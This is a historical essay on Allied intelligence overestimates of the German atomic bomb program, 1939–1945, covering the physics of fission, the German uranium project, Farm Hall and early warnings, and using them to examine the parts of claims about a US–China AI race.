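# How Allied overestimates of the German atomic bomb bear on claims of an AI race

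## Kinds of claims about a rival program, and what a bomb required

The United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and many of the scientists who pushed for the project did so because they feared Germany would build one first. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), Vannevar Bush, the engineer who chaired the committee over the American project, told the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff that Germany might be "six months or a year ahead". Germany had no program to build a bomb, only fairly small-scale research on reactors. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes how the Germans gave the work lower priority at about the time the Americans moved from research to production.

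People now make similar claims about artificial intelligence, with the United States and China as the rivals. Such a claim has several parts, and Bush's estimate was more wrong about some than others.

### What a race claim asserts

A race claim is a statement that a rival is pursuing the same technology fast enough to get there first. Anyone who makes one is committed to four separate things:

- What the rival has now. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, reports that in June 1942 the physicist Leo Szilard thought German scientists might already have a self-sustaining chain reaction. Someone might say of AI that a Chinese company has a model as good at programming as the best American one.
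- How large its lead is, meaning the time by which one side is ahead. Bush's "six months or a year" is a claim of this kind. So is "Chinese AI is eight months behind".
- How fast it is moving. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey told Bush in the summer of 1942 that it was "unsafe to assume" that the Germans had worked less efficiently than the Americans. The AI version might be that the gap shrinks by a month every quarter.
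- What it intends. By the summer of 1943, on Houghton's account, American leaders took it as settled that the Germans wanted a bomb and that the German high command backed the work. A comparable claim today would be that China's leaders have decided to reach human-level AI before the United States does, at whatever cost.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behavior) anyone can download, run and test. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. When a rival releases an open-weight model, outsiders can run it to check a claim about what the rival has now. Nobody in 1942 could do that with a German reactor. Outsiders learn much less this way about what the rival has kept back, and hardly anything about what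 it intends.

A rival's holdings, lead and pace together bear on its capability, which is what it could build. Its intention is what it has decided to build. The two diverge most over whether the rival is in a sprint, a crash program with top priority and industrial resources. The Americans were starting one. Bush asked for the highest priorities for labor and materials and estimated the total cost at around $400 million.

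Bush thought that American energy could overcome a German head start "if the race is long enough", so he welcomed every technical obstacle that both sides would have to get past. If a rival starts h months early and you work r times as fast, you draw level h/(r − 1) months after your own start. With a twelve-month handicap, that takes one year at twice the rival's speed and four years at one and a quarter times its speed. The size of a lead is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of who will finish first, and if the rival hasn't decided to build a bomb, there is no finishing date to compute.

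Wellerstein judges that Germany and the United States were in similar positions up to 1942, so a small German lead at that point was a reasonable guess. The Allies were wrong to assume that Germany would then make an all-out effort to build a bomb.

### Mirror-imaging, negative evidence and source chains

Analysts who lack information about a rival often estimate its progress by assuming that it does what their own side does, which is called mirror-imaging. Urey's forecast is a very clear example. He reasoned that the Germans had a one-year start and that an American separation plant would take two years to get running, so a German plant would be running in one year, by the summer of 1943. Apart from the head start, he based the calculation on the American program.

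Richards Heuer, who wrote for the CIA's analysts, treats mirror-imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) as sometimes unavoidable but never a basis for much confidence. It can also push an estimate down. Heuer recalls that in 1977 many American officials dismissed signs of a South African nuclear test site because, from Washington's point of view, South Africa had no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful.

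Dropping the assumption that the Germans were like the Americans does not necessarily make an analyst less worried. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American project, worried that the Germans might be different and might hit on simple solutions to problems that the Americans found hard. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer warned Groves's intelligence officer, Robert Furman, that a German might manage to separate uranium "in his kitchen sink". If separation on a small scale were possible, the absence of big factories would be less reassuring.

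Negative evidence is a failure to find traces that a real program would probably have left. Its weight depends entirely on that "probably", and the dependence can be written down:

odds of a program after an empty search = odds before × P(nothing found, if there is a program) ÷ P(nothing found, if there is none)

The last term is close to 1, because searchers seldom report a plant that doesn't exist. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent probability that a program exists. If the search would detect a real program nine times in ten, an empty result lowers that probability to about 9 percent. If it would detect one just one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47 percent.

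In the summer of 1942 Bush tried to locate German bomb plants from their water supply, the temperature of their cooling water and their sources of electricity. By late September the search had found nothing. None of the known additions to German power stations was big enough to suggest such a plant, but Germany seemed to have power to spare, so a plant could have run off the existing grid. One would therefore expect the search to find nothing whether or not a plant existed. Heuer advises asking, before writing that there is no evidence of something, whether one could realistically expect to see evidence if it were true.

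A source chain is the sequence of people who passed a report along before it reached the analyst. Szilard's suspicion about a German chain reaction came through a long one. The physicist Friedrich Dessauer told a son, who told a Dr. Marshall in Switzerland, who told Szilard. Szilard then wrote to Arthur Compton, who directed the American work on plutonium. Each of them may have been honest, but people can still repeat a guess as fact, and the analyst cannot question the original source. Long chains also make it hard to tell whether two reports are independent or repeat the same rumor.

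Lord Butler led the British inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. His report, *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (Butler 2004), puts first among the checks on any intelligence report whether the informant "has been properly quoted" at each link in the reporting chain. One source on Iraq had not been. Butler concluded that if the British had had direct access to that source, and so had correctly reported what that source said, they would have lacked their main evidence that Iraq held recently produced stocks of biological agent.

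### Fission and the chain reaction

The value of this evidence in 1942 depends on what a bomb program looks like from outside, which depends on the physics of building a bomb.

When the nucleus of a uranium atom absorbs a neutron, it may split into two smaller nuclei, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and one or more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in turn. In the resulting chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, where k is called the multiplication factor. The chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

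Most neutrons in natural uranium cause no fission, because only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. In a lump of natural uranium, k therefore stays below 1, however large the lump. The two ways around this are the two routes to a bomb.

### Separating uranium-235

One route is to remove the uranium-238. Chemical methods cannot do this because, as the Department of Energy's *Isotopes* explains, uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ only by three neutrons, a little over one percent of their weight. Engineers instead have to exploit that small difference in mass repeatedly.

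Gaseous diffusion, the method that the American reviewers rated most likely to succeed, shows why the plants are so big. Pumps force uranium hexafluoride gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. A single pass can raise the ratio of light to heavy molecules by a factor of about 1.0043 at best. Enriching uranium from 1 part in 140 of the light isotope to 90 percent means raising that ratio about 1,250 times, which takes some 1,700 perfect passes. Real passes fall far short of that, and Bush's committee was planning a plant of 4,600 units, at an estimated $150 million, to make one kilogram a day. The electromagnetic method, which bends beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets, looked no smaller. The reviewers estimated that, at its late 1942 performance, it would need at least 22,000 cells for the same output.

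### Making plutonium in a reactor

The other route keeps the uranium-238 and uses it. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so much more readily than fast ones that a chain reaction can run even in natural uranium. Engineers slow the neutrons by embedding the uranium in a moderator, a material of light atoms that neutrons bounce off. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official account, a neutron in graphite loses on average about a sixth of its energy at each collision, so it takes about a hundred collisions to go from the energy at which fission produces it to that of the surrounding material.

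Such an arrangement is a reactor, which people in the 1940s called a pile. Smyth writes its multiplication factor as k = εpfη. The factor ε accounts for the small gain from fissions that fast neutrons cause, p is the chance that a neutron slows down without uranium-238 absorbing it, f is the chance that a slow neutron then ends up in uranium instead of in the moderator or an impurity, and η is the number of new neutrons for each one the uranium absorbs. Because k exceeds 1 by only a small margin, even slightly impure graphite can lower f enough to stop the reaction. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, is an excellent moderator but scarce. By Bush's account, only one plant, in Norway, made more than a few grams of it before the war.

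Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes uranium-239. This decays into neptunium with a half-life of 23 minutes, and the neptunium decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.3 days. Plutonium-239 also splits readily, and because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two, though not easily. Smyth describes having to separate several grams of plutonium each day from several thousand grams of uranium and the intensely radioactive debris of about twenty other elements.

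A reactor has a peaceful use too, since its heat can drive a power station. Heavy water going to Germany was therefore consistent with a bomb program and also with a power program, and could not by itself settle which one the Germans had. (They were in fact working on reactors, with no great hurry about a bomb.)

### Critical mass and the size of the plants

Either material explodes only above a certain amount, the critical mass. In a small piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they split another nucleus. A larger piece has more volume for each unit of surface, so a smaller share escapes and k rises above 1. The rest of a program depends on the critical mass, and in 1942 nobody knew it well. The MAUD Committee, a British group studying the question, put it at 10 kilograms of uranium-235 in 1941, according to the Atomic Archive's *Turning the Corner*. Bush's figure was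 5 to 10 kilograms in June 1942. By December it was about 15 kilograms, with 25 for an efficient bomb, and the estimated cost of the program had risen accordingly.

Laboratory research needs far less material. Smyth notes that American chemists chose their process for extracting plutonium based on experiments with less than a milligram. A country can do a great deal of good fission research in a few university buildings that no spy or aircraft would pick out, but it can't make tens of kilograms of fissile material there.

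### The traces each route leaves

In September 1943 Oppenheimer sent Furman a list of things to look for in Germany. Furman asked other government agencies about large factories that took in raw material and sent out nothing visible. Together with Bush's earlier search, their ideas cover most of the traces either route to a bomb would have left.

| Trace | Route that leaves it | What else could explain it |
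|---|---|---|
| Purchases of uranium ore | Both | Glassmaking, radium production |
| Very heavy use of electricity | Uranium-235 separation; also some methods of making heavy water | Almost any war industry |
| Large construction with no visible product | Both | Other secret plants |
| Stocks of pure graphite or heavy water | Plutonium | Research on power reactors |
| Warm river water below a plant | Plutonium | Power stations, ordinary factories |
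| Radioactive river water | Plutonium | Natural radioactivity, at low levels |
| Physicists and chemists missing from their usual posts | Both | Radar and other war research |

Most of these clues are weak on their own. Oppenheimer pointed out that a big chemical company such as I. G. Farben could build a separation plant and hide it among its other war projects. Missing scientists were a better clue, because few people in Germany could have led the work. Oppenheimer put the whereabouts of those few at the top of the list.

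Radioactive river water is the most specific trace in the table. A large reactor needs a river to cool it, and the Nuclear Museum's *Environmental Impact of Cold War Operations* recounts that the American reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, returned warmer, radioactive water to the Columbia. Oppenheimer suggested sampling rivers some miles downstream of any suspicious plant. Someone in Germany would have had to collect the samples, and in September 1943 the Americans had nobody there to do it.

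## What Germany actually did, 1939 to 1945

Germany never got a reactor running, so no river sample could have revealed one. It also never built a plant to separate uranium-235. But German scientists studied fission for almost the whole war, and their army was the first to have an office for it.

### The army's uranium project

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. In April 1939 Abraham Esau, who headed physics at the Reich Research Council, a state body for science, gathered a group to look into uses of the new energy, nicknamed the Uranverein, or uranium club. The army took over the club when war broke out. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) attributes that decision to Karl Becker, the general and trained chemist who ran the Army Ordnance Office. Becker and his research chief, Erich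 Schumann, put Kurt Diebner, a civilian physicist in the lowest grade open to academics, in charge of the club.

The army also seized half of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, but most members of the club stayed in their own laboratories on their usual salaries. Twenty-two institutes in twelve cities shared the work. Werner Heisenberg, the Nobel Prize-winning theorist, wrote the basic theory of the reactor in December 1939 and directed experiments in Leipzig and Berlin. Diebner ran rival reactor experiments at an army site at Gottow. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured how various materials absorb neutrons. Paul Harteck, in Hamburg, worked on heavy water and, with Wilhelm Groth, on separating uranium-235. Their first method, a tube that separates gases by heat, hardly worked on uranium hexafluoride. In autumn 1941 they switched to centrifuges, which never got past the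 experimental stage.

The army restricted the exchange of results even within the club. Heisenberg told an American professor there were so few groups that "we never did an experiment twice" (Ermenc, *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*).

Becker killed himself in April 1940, after the high command blamed his office for shortages of ammunition. His successor, Emil Leeb, was a career soldier with no ties to science. The change came at a bad time for anyone in Germany who wanted a bomb. That summer, German scientists read an American paper reporting element 94, later called plutonium, and could work out that it would probably split as readily as uranium-235. Nobody in the club tried to make plutonium. Without a working reactor they would have needed a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and the only sizable one Germany finished during the war was Bothe's, which started up in 1944.

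### Heavy water instead of graphite

Heisenberg's theory left two practical moderators for a natural-uranium reactor, graphite and heavy water. Graphite was an ordinary industrial product, but Heisenberg doubted it would work because carbon absorbs some neutrons and commercial graphite contains traces of boron, which absorbs far more. Bothe and a colleague measured the absorption in the purest graphite they could get. Their figure was so high that a graphite reactor would be either impossible or enormous. Popp and colleagues date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940 and attribute it to this measurement.

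Popp and colleagues, relying on newer research, conclude that Bothe measured correctly and that German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite, which came from oil. If so, the failure was that nobody looked for a purer batch. Siemens told Heisenberg after the war that it could have made one. For decades people had thought the measurement was a mistake. Heisenberg thought Bothe had forgotten that nitrogen in the air between the graphite blocks also absorbs neutrons.

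The choice made the project depend on a single plant in Norway, which Germany had just occupied. At first the plant made about 10 kilograms of heavy water a month, as a by-product of fertilizer production. Harteck's improvements eventually raised output to 180 kilograms a month, though Allied sabotage and bombing hindered production. The first American heavy-water reactor, in 1944, needed about 6,300 kilograms, or 35 months of the Norwegian plant's best output.

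### Who decided what in 1942

People often say that Hitler cancelled a German bomb program in June 1942. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* (2023) says that he cut support that year. The editorial note to *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, in GHDI's online archive of German historical documents, says that the project "was scrapped" after the scientists met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June 1942, but doesn't mention Hitler's involvement.

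Germany had no atomic bomb program to cancel, and its nuclear research continued until 1945. Hitler made neither of the two real decisions about that research.

The army made the first decision. In December 1941, with the campaign in Russia going badly, orders came down to stop research that would not yield results in time for the war. Schumann proposed handing the uranium work back to the Research Council, and Leeb agreed. The army's own scientists disagreed, and in a report written in early 1942 they urged a move to industrial scale once the preliminary research was done. Wellerstein (2015), in *When bad history meets bad journalism*, quotes the historian Mark Walker's account of this report. The scientists estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of fissile material, which is about right, since the critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is 52 kilograms. They admitted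 that nobody could judge whether nuclear explosives were feasible until a reactor ran or large-scale isotope separation worked.

Officials outside the army also heard that a bomb was possible. In *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, given on 26 February 1942, Heisenberg explained that natural uranium captures more neutrons than its fissions produce. Pure uranium-235 would capture almost none, and the result would be an explosive "of unimaginable force", though one very hard to obtain. He added that a working reactor would produce element 94, which was probably just as powerful and much easier to extract.

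Speer made the second decision, after a meeting with Heisenberg, other scientists and senior commanders on 4 June 1942. Heisenberg said that a bomb was possible in principle but years away. Erhard Milch, a field marshal in the air force, asked how soon the Americans could have one. Heisenberg recalled answering that they could have a reactor no earlier than the end of 1942 and a bomb no earlier than the summer of 1944. The Americans did get their first reactor running at the end of 1942. According to HistoryNet, when Speer offered to build large cyclotrons, Heisenberg replied that German physicists lacked experience and would have to start with a small one. The scientists then asked for so little money that the officials concluded the work couldn't be important, and Speer gave up the idea of a major effort.

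About two weeks later, Speer mentioned the matter to Hitler in passing. As Heisenberg remembered a magazine interview with Speer, Speer said he did this deliberately, to keep Hitler from getting excited and ordering a bomb at once. Both men had reason to make 1942 look like a year of sensible choices. Even if neither man's account is reliable, no one scrapped the project. *Why Hitler Did Not Have Atomic Bombs* (Popp, 2021) lists the reactor experiments by year. Heisenberg's group in Leipzig had 164 kilograms of heavy water in the spring of 1942, and the Berlin group had about 1,500 in 1943 and 1944. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg dated the first large funds to the spring of 1942, after the February lectures.

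### The last reactor, and the scale of the effort

Air raids and shortages slowed the work from 1943, and Heisenberg's group ended up in a cave in Haigerloch, a small town in southern Germany. According to the South African Military History Society, its last experiment, in March 1945, used 1.5 tonnes of uranium, 1.5 tonnes of heavy water and 10 tonnes of graphite, which was placed around the outside to reflect neutrons back in. The physicists poured in all the heavy water they had, and the number of neutrons rose, but not enough to sustain a chain reaction. They had no control rods, so they were perhaps lucky that the experiment failed. Allied troops arrived with the Alsos mission in April.

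| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 5 to 10 million marks ($2 to $4 million) | $2 billion |
| People | Fewer than 100 in the research groups | 125,000 at the peak, in 1944 |
| Uranium metal | About 14 tonnes made in the whole war | 100 tonnes in one reactor at Oak Ridge |
| Self-sustaining reactor | None | December 1942 |

The low figure for German spending is Heisenberg's later estimate. DW gives 8 million marks, and Popp and colleagues give 10 million. Converting to dollars at 2.5 marks to the dollar somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the German economy was smaller. Popp and colleagues estimate that 2 billion marks was about as large a burden for Germany as 2 billion dollars was for the United States. Even on that basis, Germany spent between a four-hundredth and a two-hundredth of what the United States did.

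The number of people who worked on the German project is also uncertain. When Heisenberg remarked at Farm Hall that 180,000 people had worked on the American bomb, Harteck said that was a hundred times what the Germans had. That would make 1,800, and Harteck was presumably counting everyone who made uranium and heavy water for the project.

Germany spent about 2 billion marks on one new weapon, the V-2 rocket, and put some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced laborers to work on it. The Allies were therefore right to think that Germany had the resources for a crash program to build an atomic bomb, and in 1942 they had no good way of knowing that it would choose rockets instead.

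### The claim of a German test

A few writers think the accepted record is badly incomplete. In a 2005 book, the Berlin historian Rainer Karlsch claimed that German scientists and soldiers had tested three nuclear weapons near the end of the war. One test supposedly took place on the Baltic island of Rügen in the fall of 1944 (Wiegrefe, 2005, *How Close Was Hitler to the A-Bomb?*).

Most historians reject this, in large part because of the materials in the table. Germany had no working reactor or separation plant, so it had no plutonium and no useful amount of uranium-235. Karlsch's devices would therefore have had to work without much of either. Wellerstein also objects that the book mixes up several kinds of weapon, including pure-fusion bombs that would not have worked. Karlsch and Walker published a diagram they believed showed a German bomb, but it includes the American name "plutonium",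 so someone must have drawn it after the war. A successful weapons program should also appear in the hundreds of captured reports or in the private conversations of the people who ran German nuclear research, but there is no sign of one in either. This absence is strong evidence against such a program because the searchers had access to both the files and the scientists.

### Farm Hall and the critical mass

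From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, Hahn, Harteck and Diebner, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge with microphones in the rooms. The transcripts of their conversations stayed secret until 1992.

The Farm Hall transcripts should be read with some care. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, notes that the German originals have apparently disappeared, leaving only an English translation, and that the scientists may have known about the microphones. But on the night of the Hiroshima news, Walther Gerlach, who had run the research since 1944, told Hahn that they mustn't admit in front of the two Englishmen that they should have done more. He probably wouldn't have said this if he thought they were being recorded.

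The scientists had thought they were ahead of the rest of the world. Heisenberg's first reaction was that the bomb had nothing to do with uranium. Hahn reminded him that he used to say a bomb needed 50 kilograms of uranium-235 and was now saying two tons. Late that evening, alone with Hahn, Heisenberg admitted that he had not calculated the critical mass ("quite honestly I have never worked it out") and then tried to do so.

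If each fission releases two neutrons that cause further fissions, about 80 doublings will split around 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in a kilogram of uranium-235. Heisenberg assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimeters between fissions, in a random direction each time. After 80 such steps it would be, on average, √80 × 6, or about 54 centimeters, from where it began. So he wanted a ball of that radius, which he said would weigh about a ton.

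Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, point out that the ball would weigh 13 tons, but Heisenberg's method was a more serious error than his arithmetic. He required the ball to be big enough to hold a whole line of 80 generations of neutrons. Neutrons can escape in every generation, provided that on average more than one from each fission stays in the ball and causes another. The critical radius is therefore closer to one 6-centimeter step than to nine. One step is too little (a ball of that radius weighs about 17 kilograms, a third of the true critical mass), and finding the right radius requires calculating how neutrons spread and leak out. Heisenberg presented the outlines of such a calculation to the others on 14 August, eight days later.

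Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to claim, as some have, that Heisenberg understood all this during the war and hid it. I think the transcript supports them, because Heisenberg was talking privately to a colleague who had no use for a wrong answer. Though he was a very good physicist, he had most likely never calculated the number because he had never needed it. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of Alsos, went further and concluded that the Germans had not understood at all how a bomb would work. Walker's chapter *Oversimplifications* (2024) attributes that conclusion to misleading documents and Goudsmit's own prejudices.

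It probably mattered little to the outcome. The army's leaders had the 10-to-100-kilogram estimate when they gave up the project, and the British committee that persuaded the Americans used a figure in the same range.

### Why nobody tried to build a bomb

Walker (2009) writes of Germany in *The Nazi Nuclear Program* that "its leaders did not really try." Walker argues that they judged the cost and the delay too great for the war they were fighting. They didn't need a new weapon while they were winning, and once they weren't, they wanted weapons that would be ready soon. Wellerstein agrees and adds that the American decision is the one that needs explaining, since the Americans went ahead on similar information.

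Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), argued that the scientists held back on purpose. Heisenberg gave this some support when he told Ermenc that the tiny request to Speer was intentional, because "we definitely did not want to get into this bomb business". But he immediately added that he didn't want to idealize it, since the consequences for the physicists would have been extremely disagreeable if thousands of people had worked for years and produced nothing. A small request is what one would expect whether he acted from fear or from principle.

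The claim that the physicists held back for moral reasons also has a suspicious origin. On the evening of the Hiroshima news, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, suggested that they had not wanted to build a bomb "on principle". Hahn said at once that he didn't believe that. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, later called it absurd, at least as a statement about all of them, and remembered Bothe telling a meeting in September 1939, "Gentlemen, it must be done". (Weizsäcker remembered half the people there being against it.) Max von Laue, who was at Farm Hall but had done no fission work, wrote in 1959 that the group had put this version together in conversation at table, led by Weizsäcker, and that he had heard nobody mention an ethical point of view. In 1940 Weizsäcker himself had suggested to the army, without being asked, that a reactor could breed a new explosive.

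Popp and colleagues think Walker gives the scientists too much credit for effort. In his 2024 book, Walker writes that whether they tried depends on what one means by trying, and that they may well have done as much as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists could have done a great deal more. The 1942 army report drew on about 140 secret papers, none of which dealt with plutonium or with how a bomb would explode. In Britain in 1940, two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out the essentials of a uranium bomb in a few days, unprompted. Nobody in Germany wrote anything comparable, so officials there never had a proper proposal to accept or refuse, and on this view the program never started.

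I find Popp and colleagues more convincing on how hard the scientists worked, and Walker more convincing on why the state didn't push them. The two accounts are more compatible than the tone of the dispute suggests, because leaders who wanted quick results would not have demanded a bomb that no physicist was proposing.

Popp and colleagues also asked whether Germany could have succeeded. They rule out a uranium bomb, because the American separation plants alone cost about $1.2 billion. A plutonium bomb is harder to rule out. A natural-uranium reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt reactor would take 80 days to make the 6 kilograms needed for one bomb. Popp and colleagues think that if Germany had started a determined program by mid-1940, it would have had a small chance of having a few bombs in 1944. Allied scientists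 who feared a German bomb in 1940 therefore feared something unlikely but physically possible.

Gottstein, who is sympathetic to Heisenberg, writes that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that Germany could not build a bomb during the war and that its enemies probably couldn't either. Heisenberg told Ermenc that he had seen about a fifty-fifty chance that the Americans were reasoning the same way. This was mirror-imaging too, and it led the Germans to underestimate the American program at about the time the Americans were overestimating the German one.

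## First warnings of a German bomb, 1939 to 1941

The earliest sign that Germans were thinking about a uranium bomb was a published article. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a young German theorist, wrote about whether industry could use the energy of the atomic nucleus in *Die Naturwissenschaften*, the journal in which Hahn and Strassmann had announced fission. He suggested that fission research could lead to atomic weapons, and in mid-August he made the case again, more simply, in a newspaper, the *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*. Houghton reads the two articles as showing that at least some German scientists were interested in a bomb.

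*Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how the public received the discovery, calls the prospect of a bomb "common knowledge" in 1939. Szilard, who heard about fission in New York that January, worried about what others might do with it, but physicists found scientific secrecy alien, as Physics Today (1976) recounts. Flügge was behaving like other physicists when he explained the idea of a bomb in a daily paper. A government with a secret bomb project would probably have stopped him, so his articles were, if anything, weak evidence that Germany didn't have one yet.

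Americans who came home from Europe that summer described an intensive, coordinated program at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin to separate uranium isotopes by thermal diffusion. German scientists did try thermal diffusion, but the army took over the institute only after war broke out, and Harteck, who worked on the method, was in Hamburg. Houghton takes the travelers' account from Compton's 1956 memoir, and Compton may have confused what he heard in 1939 with what he learned later.

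### Czech uranium and the letter to Roosevelt

Szilard wanted to warn the American government but thought he was too little known, so he wrote a letter for his old friend Albert Einstein to sign. It is dated 2 August 1939, and GHDI's note to Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, puts its arrival in mid-October. (Houghton has it arriving in August.)

Only the last paragraph of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt is about Germany. Einstein wrote that he understood Germany had "actually stopped the sale of uranium" from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested this might be because Weizsäcker, the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry, was attached to the institute in Berlin where scientists were repeating some of the American work on uranium.

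Einstein's statement about Weizsäcker and the institute was true. He gave no source for the halt in sales, but it is plausible. Esau had gathered his group of physicists in April, and a government that has just started looking into uranium has an ordinary reason to keep its ore, whatever it hopes to make. The Americans soon did something similar. Smyth records that in June 1940 Alexander Sachs, who was lobbying for the uranium work, met Urey, an admiral and Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's uranium committee. They discussed approaching the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, and Sachs did so shortly afterwards. A German agent who learned of this might have concluded that the United States was building a bomb, though the Americans did not decide to build one for another two years.

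Retellings tend to make Einstein's letter more definite than it is. Houghton writes that it ended with a warning that the Germans might soon be dangerously ahead, and according to GHDI's note, the physicists knew about German plans for a nuclear bomb. Neither claim is in the letter. Einstein thought a chain reaction was almost certain to come soon and a bomb "much less certain", and he added that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. He asked only for someone to keep officials and physicists in touch, a supply of ore, and money to speed up the experiments.

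### Debye's institute

The best witness of these years was Peter Debye, a Dutch Nobel laureate who had directed the Berlin institute until the army moved in. He left Germany rather than become a German citizen and reached the United States in January 1940. He told American scientists that the army had forced him out and would not tell him what was going on. But he had noticed that practically everyone in Germany who knew anything about atomic physics or isotope separation "went in and out of his institute".

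Debye was right that physicists were gathering at the institute. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of the wartime reactor projects, describes a meeting on 16 September 1939 at which leading German experimentalists discussed uranium as a source of power or explosives. Schumann then made Diebner head of the institute, although its staff wanted Heisenberg. But most of the visitors returned to their own laboratories, and the institute's first aim was a reactor, which the physicists called a burner. Debye could see how many people came, but he couldn't find out what they were trying to make, which was what the Americans most needed to know.

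Urey reported Debye's account to Bush in a letter in June 1942, when it was two and a half years old and the German army had already given up the project. He also passed on a story he had heard in 1940 from a Colonel Zoring, an American observer with the German army in France. A German officer trying to recruit French physicists for war research had said that the German physicists were all busy with atomic work. This was wrong, since the research groups never had as many as a hundred people. The officer may have believed it, or may have wanted to impress a Frenchman, and the remark reached Bush through two other people.

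Urey's most specific news, which came from British sources in December 1941, was that the Germans were making "heavy paraffin" from Norwegian heavy hydrogen. Compton later wrote that this could only be for the moderator of a reactor. If he was right, the news was evidence of reactor research but did not show what the reactor was for.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Frisch and Peierls (1940), the two refugees in Britain who had worked out the essentials of a uranium bomb, wrote in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that they had "no information" that anyone else had had the same idea. Because the relevant theory was all public, they thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon. They thought it equally possible that nobody there had seen the connection between separating isotopes and a bomb, and they asked the British to keep the memorandum secret so as not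 to give a German scientist the idea. Heisenberg did know that pure uranium-235 would explode, but no German physicist turned that into a proposal.

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that a German plant for separating uranium isotopes might be too small to attract attention. They suggested watching the uranium mines under German control, recent German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented a thermal diffusion method for separating isotopes.

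The warning in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* depended on a mistake. In the technical half, Frisch and Peierls estimated that a neutron in uranium-235 travels 2.6 centimeters before it causes a fission. They put the critical radius at 0.8 times that distance, about 2.1 centimeters, which gives a mass of 600 grams. According to a note added in 1994, their estimate of how easily a neutron hits a nucleus was about three times too high. With the right value, a neutron travels three times as far, so the critical radius is three times as large and the mass is 27 times as large. Other rough assumptions account for the rest of the gap between 600 grams and the true figure of 52 kilograms.

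Frisch and Peierls imagined a plant of 100,000 separation tubes making 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. The plant would have produced their estimated critical mass in six days, but it would have needed about seventeen months to make 52 kilograms, the modern figure for a bare sphere. A plant that large might have attracted attention. Harteck was also finding that the tubes hardly worked.

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940 made a case for starting work that didn't depend mainly on evidence about Germany. Its main argument was that no shelter would protect people against such a bomb, so the best reply was to be able to threaten the same in return. Separating the uranium would take months even if all went well, so a country that waited until Germany had the bomb would start too late. This is a good argument for starting when there is a real possibility that the other side will succeed, as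 there was in 1940. But it doesn't help estimate how far the other side has got, and it applies equally to any country with competent physicists, so it gives no basis for deciding when to stop.

### Reiche's message

The most direct warning came from inside Germany, through Fritz Reiche, a theoretical physicist who had lost his chair at Breslau in 1933 because he was Jewish and who finally got out of Berlin in March 1941. Bederson (2005), in *Fritz Reiche and the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars*, relying on Powers, describes a message that the physicist Fritz Houtermans had him memorize before he left. According to the message, the German government was serious about making atomic bombs, and the Americans should hurry. Heisenberg and others were trying to hinder the work, it continued, but could not hold out against the pressure much longer.

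Houtermans, a former Communist who had been imprisoned by Stalin and then by the Gestapo, took a great risk in sending this warning. But he was not especially well placed to know what the government wanted. Tucci (2024), in *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans*, recounts that he had started work that January in a private laboratory run by the inventor Manfred von Ardenne, outside the army's project. He did know the physics, and in August 1941 he wrote a report of about thirty pages arguing that element 94 would split as readily as uranium-235 and that one could make a bomb. Ardenne sent it to the minister of posts, and members of the uranium club received copies. Edoardo Amaldi, Houtermans's biographer, thought the report had so little effect because it never reached the political and military leadership.

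The message was right that Germans were doing research that could lead to a bomb, but wrong about the pressure, which soon eased. On 5 December 1941 Schumann wrote to the institute directors that the work was justified only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". Houtermans himself recalled after the war that by autumn 1941 there was no danger of a bomb being ready in time to be used. His statement about Heisenberg is harder to judge. It fits Heisenberg's later account, but it reached Princeton at third hand.

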